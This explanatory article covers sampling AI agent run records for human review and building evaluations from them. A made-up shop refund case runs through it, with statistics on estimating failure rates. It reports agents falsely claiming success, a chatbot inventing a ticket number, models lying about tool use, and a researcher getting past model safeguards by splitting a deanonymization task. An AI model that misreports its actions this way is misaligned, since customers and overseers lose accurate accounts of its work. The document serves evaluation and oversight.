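# Sampling agent trajectories for human review and turning them into evaluations

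## From a live agent run to a test case

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as looking up an order, changing a booking, or sending money. Companies that run agents usually record each run, and they soon have far more records than anyone can read. Sampling agent trajectories means choosing which of those records people will review. Some of the reviewed records become tests, which the company reruns whenever it changes the agent.

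In an invented example, an online shop's customer-service agent handles 50,000 runs a week, and its reviewers can read 200 of them, or 0.4%. That gap is realistic. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators took about 20 minutes per run to check errors that a language model had already flagged in simulated customer-service runs. At that pace, reviewing 200 runs would take 67 hours, most of a working week for two people, and reviewing all 50,000 would take more than 400 full-time reviewers.

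The agent is ordinary too. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025) describes agents that look up orders, process refunds and update customer records with no human involved. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports three additions to the same product line.

### One refund, step by step

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the conversation so far and either writes a message or asks for a tool, meaning a function in some other system such as an order database or a payment service. That request is a tool call. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop goes round again. Here is one short run at the invented shop:

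1. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the $48 back.
2. The model calls the order tool, which returns the order: one kettle, $48, delivered four days ago, paid by card.
3. The model calls the policy tool. Damaged goods qualify for a refund within 30 days, and amounts under $100 need no manager.
4. The model calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The tool returns an error, because the stored card details have expired.
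5. The model writes to the customer that the $48 refund is on its way and should arrive within five days.
6. The customer says thank you and closes the chat.

Everything in that list belongs to the trajectory, the complete record of the run. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a paper on storing such records, defines it as the sequence of requests, messages and tool executions produced while completing a task. Engineers also call it a trace or a transcript. The stored record often includes the run's settings (model, tool versions and random seed), timeouts and error codes. When an agent hands work to subagents, the trajectory branches into a tree.

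The outcome, by contrast, is the state of the world after the run. Here, the shop's refunds table has no entry for the kettle, and the customer is still $48 short.

Now suppose the shop rebuilds the situation as a test, with the same order, policy and expired card, and a second model playing the customer. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this test a task and each attempt at it a trial. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so a single trial is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. An agent that succeeds in three out of four trials on average has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

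A grader decides whether a trial passed. It can be a piece of code, a person or a language model working from written criteria, and one task can have several. Anthropic's sample refund task checks the database for a processed refund, checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the amount to $100 or less, caps the conversation at ten turns, and uses a language model to grade the tone. A judge is a language model that labels trajectories in place of a human reviewer.

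### Why the final message is not enough

The kettle run looks like a success if you read only its last two messages, in which the agent confirms the refund and the customer is grateful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this pattern "false success", meaning that the agent claims to have completed something but the state of the environment contradicts the claim.

Agents often claim success after failing, at least in simulation. Advani took 9,876 published trajectories from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which code compares the final state with the correct one. The agents failed 1,730 times, and in 616 of those failures (36%), or roughly one in sixteen of all runs, the closing message claimed success. Pattern matching on the closing message produced the labels, and human checks of 200 of them agreed 91.5% of the time. False claims of success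 appeared in a little under half of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani does not call that the cause, since only one domain worked this way. Still, a shopper waiting five days for a card refund is clearly less able to check the agent's claim than the telecom customer was.

A case outside the laboratory shows how hard it is to tell from text alone whether an agent did what it said. KIRO 7 reported in *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket* that Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, asked Facebook's support chatbot whether it was really escalating a problem with a page name. The bot said it was and gave him a case number. When questioned further, it replied that the number was fake and that it had created no ticket. That reply is also only text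 from the bot, so Meta's ticket records would be needed to confirm whether a ticket existed. Meta did not respond to the station's requests for comment.

Using a judge model does not remove the problem. Advani tested five judge models under several sets of instructions, asking them to separate false successes from real ones. No combination scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, even when the judge had the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to answer "completed", whether or not anything had happened. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. In the kettle example, though, a query to the refunds table shows whether the refund was issued, without any judge.

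The opposite mistake is to look only at the outcome. An agent can refund the right amount without verifying who is asking, and the final database entry will still be correct. Cao, Driouich and Thomas named this "corrupt success", and by Advani's summary of their work, 27% to 78% of the successes reported on an earlier version of the benchmark involved some breach of procedure. The expected outcome can also be wrong. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its Opus 4.5 model failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the official answer. So a reviewer needs both the trajectory and the outcome, and sometimes has to question the grader.

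### From the record to the test suite

Before the shop can use the kettle run as a test case, it has to record the run. It then defines a pool, the set of recorded trajectories it will sample from, such as last week's completed conversations. It draws a sample from the pool, and reviewers read and label those trajectories. If the kettle run is among the 200, someone notices the error in step 4 and the claim in step 5, and the shop promotes the run, which means moving the trajectory, or a task made from it, into a lasting collection. The shop then tests each new version of the agent on that collection. The last stage is refreshing the collection, because refund policies and tools change, and without updates it gradually stops reflecting the agent's real work.

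"Trace promotion" is an informal name for the fifth of these stages, and similar wording appears in some documentation. Drupal's *Production traces*, a guide to an evaluation tool for websites, has reviewers label each trace pass, fail or defer and then "promotes the interesting ones into datasets", while the vendor Braintrust writes of "dataset promotion". Plainer wording is more common, as in Judgment Labs' *Add production traces to a dataset* or Microsoft's *Convert agent traces into evaluation datasets (preview)*. Traces can also have uses other than testing the agent. The Drupal tool can add a labelled trace to a reference set for checking judges, and Microsoft's can turn traces into training data.

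Each promoted run should be deliberately assigned to either a regression suite or a capability suite. A regression suite covers behaviour that already works and should keep working. Anthropic puts its expected pass rate at nearly 100%, so any drop is a warning. A capability suite measures improvement on tasks that the agent often fails at first. Once the shop has fixed the expired-card fault, the kettle task belongs in the regression suite. If the agent usually mishandles partial refunds on orders split across two cards, a task that tests this belongs in the capability suite. Once the agent masters the task, it can move to the regression suite to check that the agent still handles it reliably.

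Neither pass rate measures how often the agent succeeds in live traffic. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is sensible advice for building tests, but because the tasks were chosen from cases that had gone wrong, failing 20 of 50 doesn't mean that the agent fails 40% of its customers.

### Estimating a rate and finding failures

The same caution applies one stage earlier, when the shop decides which 200 runs to read. It might want to estimate how often the agent wrongly claims to have issued a refund, or to collect examples of that failure so that engineers can fix it. To estimate the rate, it needs to know each run's chance of being selected, which is simplest if every run has the same chance. If it wants examples, it is better off favouring runs that look suspicious.

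Suppose that 1,000 of the week's 50,000 runs, or 2%, contain a false refund claim. A random sample of 200 runs should include about four of them, which gives a fair but rough estimate of the rate and few examples for an engineer to work with. A failure that occurs in one run in 10,000 would appear in such a weekly sample about once a year. Now suppose that reviewers sample only from the 2,000 runs in which the refund tool returned an error, 800 of which contain a false claim. A batch of 200 would yield about 80 examples. But its 40% failure rate would be twenty times the rate across all runs, and it could never include the 200 false claims that occurred without a tool error.

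Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026), in *Signals*, made this kind of comparison using recorded runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They drew three batches of 100 runs from one pool. Three annotators then marked whether each run gave a developer a concrete idea for improving the agent, without knowing which batch the run came from.

| How the batch was chosen | Failed runs | Runs useful to a developer |
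|---|---|---|
| At random | 37 | 54 |
| Long conversations (ten or more user messages) | 70 | 74 |
| Signals such as repeated tool calls or user corrections | 52 | 82 |

Treating the long conversations as a fair sample would give a failure rate nearly double the random estimate. The table also shows that developers did not learn the most from the batch with the most failures, so a failed run is not the same as a useful one. The difference between 74 and 82 is small enough to be due to chance, but both figures are too far above 54 for chance to explain.

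Older professions have rules that keep the two purposes separate. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence for audits of public companies, an auditor may select items because they are suspicious, unusual or prone to risk, but may not project the results onto the whole population. The US Internal Revenue Service runs separate audit programmes. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes one that audits about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups of taxpayers, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The other selects returns that look likely to owe more, and its results are left out of that estimate.

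When a user asks Microsoft's tool for a dataset from last week's traces, the default setting drops low-content messages and thins out near-identical requests. Microsoft calls the result representative, which is true in the sense that it covers many kinds of request. But if 3,000 customers hit the same broken refund and describe it in much the same words, thinning may leave only a handful of their requests, and the share of refund failures in the dataset then won't reflect their share in the traffic.

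One batch can serve both purposes if the shop sets each run's chance of selection in advance and records it. It could draw 100 runs from the 2,000 with a refund error and 100 from the other 48,000. Each run in the first group then represents 20 runs, and each run in the second represents 480. If reviewers find 40 false claims in the first group and none in the second, the estimate for the week is 800. One false claim in the second group would raise it to 1,280, and this sensitivity to a single run is a drawback of the design. The true figure of 1,000 lies between the two estimates, and engineers get their 40 examples in either case.

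Henderson and colleagues found the same trade-off in real tax data. Their method favored high-risk returns while keeping each return's probability of selection known. It recovered about as much money as rival methods and gave an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of underpayment. Selecting the returns with the highest predicted yield also brought in good revenue, but it produced substantially biased population estimates. Adding even a small share of random audits removed much of that bias, but wasn't guaranteed to remove all of it.

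## Which runs are recorded and available for review

Reviewers can sample only from the runs the shop still has. Monitoring software may have discarded a run to save space or stored it without the text a reviewer needs, or the customer may never have agreed to let anyone read it. These gaps arise before sampling, so careful selection of the 200 runs can't fix them.

### Deciding at the start or at the end of a run

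OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a guide from an open-source project that sets shared formats for monitoring data, describes two ways of keeping only some traces. In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, before the run's outcome is known. It usually keeps a fixed percentage of traces, using their identifiers to make an effectively random selection. In tail sampling, the software waits until it has all or most of the trace and then applies rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error.

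Head sampling is simple, costs little to run, and keeps an unbiased random sample of the traffic, but it discards most rare events. Suppose that 20 of the week's 50,000 runs are seriously bad, say because the agent refunded a stranger's order, and that the shop keeps 1% of runs at random. The chance that it discards all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of keeping at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the shop would have to keep about 14% of all its runs.

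Keeping only a random 500 of the week's 50,000 runs does not affect reviewers who read at random. If they draw 200 runs, each of the week's runs has a 0.4% chance of being read, and they have about an 8% chance of reading at least one of the 20 bad runs, whether they draw from the 500 or from all 50,000. It does affect reviewers who search for a particular problem, because one that occurs in only 20 runs will usually be absent from the 500. OpenTelemetry notes that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less often represents the other 99% very accurately, but that applies to common behavior and not to a problem this rare.

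Tail sampling does better if the bad runs have something in common that a rule can detect. Suppose that 2,000 of the week's runs contain a tool error, including 12 of the 20 bad ones:

| What the shop keeps | Runs stored per week | Bad runs kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50,000 | 20 |
| 1% at random | 500 | 0.2 |
| Every run with a tool error | 2,000 | 12 |
| Every run with a tool error, plus 1% of the rest | 2,480 | about 12 |

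The error rule alone cannot keep the other eight bad runs. Adding 1% of the remaining runs gives each of those eight a small chance of being kept, and gives the shop some ordinary runs for comparison. The rule could miss even the kettle run from the previous section if the refund tool reports the expired card as a normal text reply rather than as an error.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because the software must hold every trace until it decides whether to keep it. *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the documentation for OpenTelemetry's module, lists a default wait of 30 seconds and a default limit of 50,000 traces in memory. All parts of a trace must reach the same copy of the software. In the version described in *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, from the monitoring vendor Grafana, the 30 seconds start when the first part of the trace arrives. An agent that takes two minutes to reach the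 refund tool could therefore lose its trace before anything has gone wrong. An optional size limit immediately drops any trace that exceeds it. This setting is risky for agents, because the long conversations in Chen, Hafeez and Paracha's comparison failed nearly twice as often as randomly chosen ones.

The shop may not need to discard any runs. Its 50,000 runs a week come to about five a minute. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling once a system produces 1,000 traces a second, and advises against it at tens of small traces a second or fewer. But agent traces can be large. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) puts long tasks at more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Storage grows faster than that figure suggests because each request to the model repeats the conversation so far, as *TrajectoryDB* explains.

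Even a rough upper estimate of the storage needed is manageable. A run with 40 model requests that ends at 100,000 tokens would send about two million tokens, or 8 megabytes at four bytes each. If every run at the shop were that long, a week of runs would take up 400 gigabytes. *TrajectoryDB* reports twentyfold compression of its own production data with a standard tool, which would reduce that to about 20 gigabytes. Most refund chats are far shorter. Storage is a different problem for the largest operators. The same paper estimates that a one-gigawatt data center would produce about 35 petabytes a day if it stored all its model inputs and outputs.

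### What a usable record contains

Keeping a trace does not guarantee that anyone can review it. Some models don't expose their reasoning, but a reviewer can do a good deal without it if the record holds the following:

- a conversation identifier, which links all the requests in one chat
- the version of the agent and the exact model that answered
- the arguments the agent passed to each tool, and the results
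- the outcome, with the date on which someone checked it
- the chance with which the shop kept the run

Standard formats cover some of this. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still marked as in development, has fields for the conversation, the agent version and the type of any error. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied, which matters when a supplier updates a model without changing its name. It has no field for whether the customer received the refund, so the shop has to add that itself, for instance with a nightly job that looks up each promised refund in the refunds table.

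OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells toolmakers not to capture instructions, messages, model outputs, tool arguments or tool results unless the user opts in. Under those default settings, the kettle run would appear as a few model calls and three tool calls, one of them with an error, and nobody could tell that the agent had promised a refund. Even if the user opts in, the field for a tool's result applies only to successful calls, so the shop may need to store the reason for a failed refund separately.

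Other products instead record inputs and outputs by default. One is the development kit described in *Build AI agent evals from production conversations*, a guide from the software-monitoring company Sentry. The guide recommends turning recording off on routes that handle sensitive data, and its export script then leaves those conversations out. At the shop, those routes might well be payments and identity checks, where mistakes do the most harm.

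Sentry's export also reduces each conversation to the customer's first message and the agent's last, plus totals such as the number of tool errors. This is convenient for building a dataset, but it omits the middle of the kettle run, where the refund failed, so a reviewer would have to open the full conversation to see that part.

A run's chance of being kept is the easiest item to forget and the hardest to reconstruct. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* defines a value that each trace can carry, which software can use to calculate this chance. The "adjusted count" is one divided by this chance, so a run kept at 1% represents 100 runs.

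The pool in the last row of the table has 2,000 error runs and 480 others, so error runs make up 81% of the pool but only 4% of the traffic. If reviewers draw 200 runs at random from this pool, each run has about an 8% chance of selection. An error run in the sample then represents about 12 of the week's runs, while an ordinary run represents 1,240 because it had only a 1% chance of entering the pool. Without a record of these chances, the shop would probably treat the two alike and conclude that tool errors dominate its service. Even with that record, weighting cannot correct for the absence of a group that had no chance of being kept.

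### Joining traces and separating versions

One chat often produces several traces. In Sentry's setup, each request from the customer's browser creates its own trace, and the conversation identifier joins them. Unless the shop links the traces this way, reviewers see only fragments of the conversation. Randomly sampling by trace identifier makes the fragmentation worse. If a conversation has five traces and the shop keeps 1% of traces, it has about a 5% chance of keeping some part of the conversation and a one in ten billion chance of keeping all of it.

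Deciding once per conversation whether to keep its traces would fix this. OpenTelemetry lets a trace carry the random number used to make that decision, so the shop could derive one number from the conversation identifier and attach it to every trace in the conversation.

Fragments also distort a random sample. If the shop samples traces instead of conversations, a conversation with ten traces is ten times as likely to come up as a conversation with one, so long conversations would again raise the apparent failure rate.

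It is often unclear when a session has ended. In the production data behind *TrajectoryDB*, hours or days could separate consecutive requests in one workflow, and a few sessions lasted weeks. A short inactivity cut-off splits such a run in two, while a long one leaves many inactive sessions open. Where identifiers are missing, engineers may have to match requests by the text they share. They also can't rely on the last request to contain the whole history, because in 80% of sessions the software had shortened, summarized or edited earlier context.

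If the kettle customer comes back on day six to ask where the money is, the new chat gets a new identifier. Separately, the first chat looks like a success and the second like a routine question about payment times, but together they show a broken promise. The shop could connect them if both records included the order number. Applying the same rule every week matters more than whether the shop counts them as one session or two.

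Runs from different agent versions, by contrast, need to be kept separate. Suppose the shop updates its agent midweek, and the old version made 880 false refund claims in 20,000 runs while the new one made 120 in 30,000. The pooled rate is 2%, but the rate fell from 4.4% to 0.4% with the update. Mixing the two versions would hide that improvement, and reviewers would spend much of their time on a fault that engineers had already fixed.

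Real changes between versions can be this uneven. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations across several models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of what they call lying about tools rose from 65 to about 207 per 100,000 replies, while false claims to be working in the background fell from 16 to about 8. Rates also changed while the same model stayed in service, and for the typical category these changes were larger than those from one model to the next. The researchers caution that OpenAI also changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, during those periods. The shop's definition of "version" should therefore cover the prompt, the tools and the refund policy as well as the model.

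### Consent, access and retention

Customers wrote to the shop about a kettle, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the reuse of their personal data for a new purpose. Broadly, the shop needs consent, a specific basis in law, or a new purpose compatible with the original one. It may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, and in many circumstances customers can have their data erased. The regulation doesn't settle whether reading support chats to test an agent is compatible with answering them. That depends partly on what the shop told its customers and what safeguards it uses, so the shop should work this out before building the pool.

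For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the conversation text apart from the technical trace, with separate access controls. An engineer investigating slow responses can then see the timings without reading anyone's messages. The shop's deletion rules have to cover both stores, because the specification has the text uploaded even when the sampler discards the trace.

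The retention period also limits which failures the shop can study. If it deletes conversations after 30 days and a customer disputes a missing refund with the bank after 60, the trajectory is gone by the time the complaint arrives. A longer period would catch more of these cases but require the shop to hold more personal data. As a compromise, the shop could delete ordinary runs quickly and keep those with an open complaint. Its older data would then consist largely of complaints, so it would need to record this rule to keep reviewers from concluding that the agent used to perform worse than it did.

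Removing names and account numbers reduces the risk, but less than it used to. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to a single person. This took only a few ordinary prompts, and Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks.

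Larger tests had similar results. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that matches pseudonymous profiles using only what people wrote. At its best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the Netflix Prize data, a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. In the test with the least information, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. The agents also identified specific people from redacted conversations with AI systems, which are the data in these tests most similar to the shop's logs.

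Someone who wrote only about a cracked kettle leaves much less public information to match against a transcript than a scientist or regular forum user does. But the shop's own staff don't need public information. Anyone who can search the orders table for a $48 kettle delivered on a certain day can find the customer in seconds, even if the transcript has no name. Limiting who can open both the transcripts and the orders table probably protects that customer more than redaction does. Removing names may not be enough legally, either. The EU regulation's test for anonymous data considers the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, including their cost and the available technology, and language models have lowered that cost.

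Careless redaction can also hide an agent's errors. If the software replaces every order number with the same placeholder, a reviewer can't see that the agent refunded the wrong order. The software can avoid this by consistently replacing each real number with its own invented one. The shop should also check the outcome before it removes the real numbers, because it can't look up the refund afterwards.

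### What OpenAI's exclusions leave unknown

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to test whether replaying old conversations with a new model could forecast its behavior after release. They used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and automatically removed identifying information first. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from the API (the service through which other companies build on OpenAI's models) and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also excluded conversations with file attachments for technical reasons.

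Most of these exclusions have an obvious privacy or practical reason, and the researchers say their rates best represent the filtered traffic, which is mainly consumer chat without documents. A company like the shop, which might run its agent through the API, can't assume these rates apply to its agent. The rates also don't cover someone who uploads a contract and asks for a summary. The study found only one significant new kind of misbehavior in the period, a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. That finding applies to ChatGPT traffic and offers little reassurance about Codex, where an agent can edit files and run commands.

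The team separately examined about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, which added a type of work missing from the first dataset but none of the customers it left out. The runs came only from traffic for which the team had the full state of the code, and OpenAI's staff may not use a coding agent as customers do.

A larger sample would not fix any of this. Suppose 30% of the shop's customers refuse to let it reuse their chats, and reviewers estimate that 2% of the other 35,000 runs, or 700, contain false claims. None or all of the remaining 15,000 runs could contain false claims, so the rate for the whole week could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. The extremes are implausible, but reading more of the 35,000 runs would not rule them out.

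If its privacy terms allow, the shop can learn about the excluded runs without reading them. It can count them by reason for exclusion and compare their tool-error rates with those in the pool. It can also check what share of refund requests in each group ended with an entry in the refunds table. Similar figures would give the shop more reason to apply the 2% to all customers, though they wouldn't prove that it applies. If refunds failed twice as often among the excluded customers, the shop would know that its reviewers were reading the easier part of the traffic.

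## Measuring how often the agent fails

To estimate how often its agent fails, the shop can draw 200 of the week's 50,000 runs at random, have people read them, and count the failures. If they find 10, the estimated failure rate is 5%, or about 2,500 failed runs in the week, provided the sample was drawn from all of the week's runs. A different 200 runs would probably have produced a different count, so the shop also needs to know how far 5% might be from the true rate.

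### How far off a random sample can be

A confidence interval is a range of rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 10 failures in 200 runs, the exact 95% interval is about 2.4% to 9.0%, or roughly 1,200 to 4,500 failed runs a week. A random sample would contain 10 or more failures only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 2.4%, and 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 9.0%. If a shop calculated such an interval every week, the interval would contain the true rate in at least 95% of weeks.

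Many tools use a shortcut based on the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a rate p estimated from n random runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), here about 1.5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of 2.0% to 8.0%, whose upper limit is slightly too low. The shortcut breaks down when reviewers find no failures, because it gives a range of 0% to 0%.

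The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of reviews, so the shop would have to read 800 runs instead of 200 to halve it. Estimating the failure rate to within one percentage point either way would take about 1,800 reviews, or nine weeks of the reviewers' time. The size of the pool barely matters. A random sample of 200 runs gives about as precise an estimate for a pool of 5 million as for one of 50,000.

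Comparisons between weeks are even less reliable. If the reviewers find 10 failures one week and 18 the next, the estimated rate has nearly doubled, but two samples from an unchanged agent would differ by at least that much about 12% of the time. The shop has good reason to read more runs, but not enough evidence yet to roll back its latest update.

### When reviewers find no failures

Surgeons have a similar problem when a series of operations has passed without a certain complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends assuming that if no events occur in n cases, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. This "rule of three" works for n above 30. If the shop's reviewers read 200 random runs and find no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 750 failed runs a week.

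If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, which is where the three comes from. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas the interval for 10 failures split it between two ends. A two-sided interval for zero failures in 200 runs would reach 1.8%.

By the same calculation, the shop would need to review about 30,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. At 200 reviews a week, that would take nearly three years.

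Testing each prompt more times can reveal many more prompts that cause failures while barely changing the estimated failure rate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 5,694 safety-test prompts. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of responses were unsafe, and with 150 per prompt the figure was 7.54%. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. The labels came from an automated judge that agreed with a human on 80% of a sample, so the counts are approximate.

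The shop may also want to know how often to expect new kinds of failure. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs reviewed. Suppose that four of the 10 failures are false refund claims and each of the other six is the only one of its kind. The estimated chance that the next run contains a new kind of failure is then 6/200, or 3%. Since the overall failure rate is 5%, more than half of next week's failures would be of kinds the reviewers haven't seen.

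*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit that stays valid however often a team checks it, even after every run. Teams like to stop testing when their results seem good enough, but an ordinary 95% limit holds only for a sample size chosen in advance. A team that checks an ordinary limit every week until it falls below a target will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

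The researchers tested it by repeatedly sampling from about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance of finding a new kind of failure started at about 15% and fell slowly. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%. It would have needed fewer with a coarser list of kinds, so the result depends heavily on what counts as new. The limit also ignores how harmful each failure is. As Li and colleagues point out, no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an almost impossible event could do unlimited damage.

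### Weighting an uneven sample

The shop may not want a simple random sample. Refund requests make up only 4% of its runs, or 2,000 a week, so 200 random runs would include about eight refund requests. Suppose instead that reviewers read 100 refund runs and 100 others, and find 20 failures among the refund runs and three among the others.

Adding these up gives 23 failures in 200 runs, or 11.5%. That figure is badly wrong as an estimate for the whole service, because half of the sample comes from a group that makes up 4% of the traffic. The stratified estimate multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of all runs:

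estimated rate = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2) + …

Here that is 0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 3%, or 3.7%. The groups are called strata, and the shop can define them by topic, by agent version, or by signals such as tool errors. Every run must belong to exactly one stratum, and the shop must know each stratum's size.

Weighting each reviewed run by one divided by its chance of selection gives the same answer. The weights are 20 and 480, as in the earlier sample of tool errors, so the 20 refund failures represent 400 failed runs and the other three failures represent 1,440. The total is 1,840, or 3.7% of the 50,000 runs. This method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper.

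Inverse-probability weights are more flexible than strata because they also handle overlapping samples. Suppose reviewers draw 100 runs from the whole week and another 100 from the refund runs. Either draw can select a refund run, so its total chance of selection is about 5.2% and it counts for about 19 runs. Any other run has a 0.2% chance and counts for 500.

The 100/100 sample is again sensitive to single runs with large weights. A fourth failure among the ordinary runs would have raised the estimate from 3.7% to 4.6%. Li and colleagues limit this by always drawing a fixed share of the sample from ordinary traffic. If half of the shop's reviews go to a simple random sample of all runs, no reviewed run can count for more than twice what it would in a fully random sample. Reviewers can choose the other half however they like, as long as they record each run's chance of being selected.

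### Dividing the reviews between groups

Weighting removes the bias of the 100/100 split, but the split still wastes reviews. The standard error of the stratified estimate is the square root of a sum over the strata, where each term is

(share of the stratum)² × p(1 − p) / (number of reviews in the stratum).

For the 100/100 split, this gives 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample of 200. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the ordinary runs, which make up 96% of the traffic but received only half the reviews. The 200 stratified reviews give an estimate of the overall rate about as precise as 130 random reviews would.

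Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934, gives the split with the smallest standard error. In the modern notation of *TS-Neyman* (2026), each stratum should receive reviews in proportion to N × S, where N is its size and S is the standard deviation of the results within it. For a yes-or-no label, S is √(p(1 − p)). S is 0.40 for refund runs and 0.17 for other runs, so N × S is 800 for refund runs and about 8,190 for the others. Refund runs should therefore get 9% of the 200 reviews, or 18. Their share of reviews is higher than their 4% share of traffic because their results vary more, but 18 is still far fewer than 100.

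| How the shop divides 200 reviews | Refund runs read | Failures found, on average | Standard error, all runs | Standard error, refund runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 8 | 7 | 1.3 points | 14 points |
| Neyman allocation | 18 | 9 | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Equal split | 100 | 23 | 1.6 points | 4 points |

Neyman allocation beats the simple random sample by less than a tenth of a point, so the shop in this example would gain almost nothing from it. The equal split gives the least precise estimate of the overall failure rate, but it measures the refund failure rate far more precisely and gives engineers three times as many failures to study. If the shop is mainly worried about refunds, the equal split is a reasonable choice, even though the overall estimate is slightly less precise.

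Neyman allocation also requires an estimate of how much the results vary in each stratum before anyone has read the runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, suggests deciding how often to repeat each test question by taking a small first sample, estimating the standard deviations from it, and using those estimates to allocate the rest of the budget. But a small first sample can give a poor estimate. If the shop starts with 10 refund runs and finds no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula would assign refunds no further reviews. At a true failure rate of 20%, this would happen about one time in nine. Setting a minimum number of reviews per stratum reduces this risk.

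A language model's guesses can replace the first sample, with mixed results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty about test questions to guide how many to sample from each group when testing a larger model. This reduced the squared error to 83.7% of the error under uniform sampling. Sampling from the same groups in proportion to their size reduced it to 91.4%.

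Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found much larger effects in both directions. They took datasets that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the items each sampling method selected, usually a quarter of the total. They could then compare every estimate with the true average. For 19 systems that answer questions with cited evidence, they sorted the answers into ten strata by an automatic score and used the scores to set Neyman-style quotas. Compared with proportional quotas, this lowered the squared error for 13 systems and raised it for the other six. The changes ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase.

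The worst result came from overconfident automatic scores. In one system's top stratum, the scores were close to 1, which suggested that nearly all the answers were well supported, so the method cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five. People judged only 77% of those answers to be supported. A judge that confidently passes false refund claims would cause the same problem at the shop, because reviewers would be assigned fewer of the runs they most need to read.

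Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a simpler method, which divides the items into strata by judge score, samples each stratum in proportion to its size, and takes the weighted average of the human labels. On their datasets of human preferences, leaving out the score strata raised the squared error by between 7% and 62%. The number of strata should suit the labeling budget. With 100 labels on one dataset, ten score bands in each of four task groups made 40 strata, 30 of which received only two labels each. Five bands per group worked better.

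### Runs that fail together

The standard errors so far treat runs as independent, but runs from the same customer tend to be similar. Someone with an expired card may ask for the same refund three times, and a business customer may send hundreds of nearly identical requests through a script.

If reviewers draw individual runs at random, the interval is correct for that week's 50,000 runs, even if runs by the same customer are correlated. If they instead pick 50 customers and read four runs from each, which is convenient because the context carries over, they learn less than they would from 200 runs drawn at random. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per customer and r is the correlation between two runs by the same customer. With m = 4 and r = 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1.9. The 200 reviews then give about as much information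 as 105 runs drawn at random, and the standard error for a 5% failure rate rises from 1.5 percentage points to 2.1.

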